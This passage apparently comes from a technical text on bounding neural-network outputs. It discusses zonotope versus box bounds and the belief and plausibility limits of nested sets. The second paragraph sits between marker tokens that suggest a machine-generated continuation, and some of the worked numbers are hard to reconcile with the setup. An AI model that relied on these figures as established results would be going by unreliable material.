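Then x1 + x2 = 0.8·ε1 + 0.1·ε2 is at most 0.9, so h2 is at most 0.9 and y1 = h1 - h2 is at least -0.9. The event y1 ≤ -1 therefore has probability at most 10%. Using the smallest box around this zonotope would not prove this bound, because the box contains the point (1.5, 0.9), where y1 = -1.8.

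Nested sets always give one-sided bounds. If an event contains some point of the innermost set, it meets every set and has plausibility 1. If it contains no such point, no set lies inside it and its belief is 0. In the example with uniform inputs, nested sets cannot give a range as narrow as [0.25, 0.251] for P(y2 ≥ 2), however many we use.
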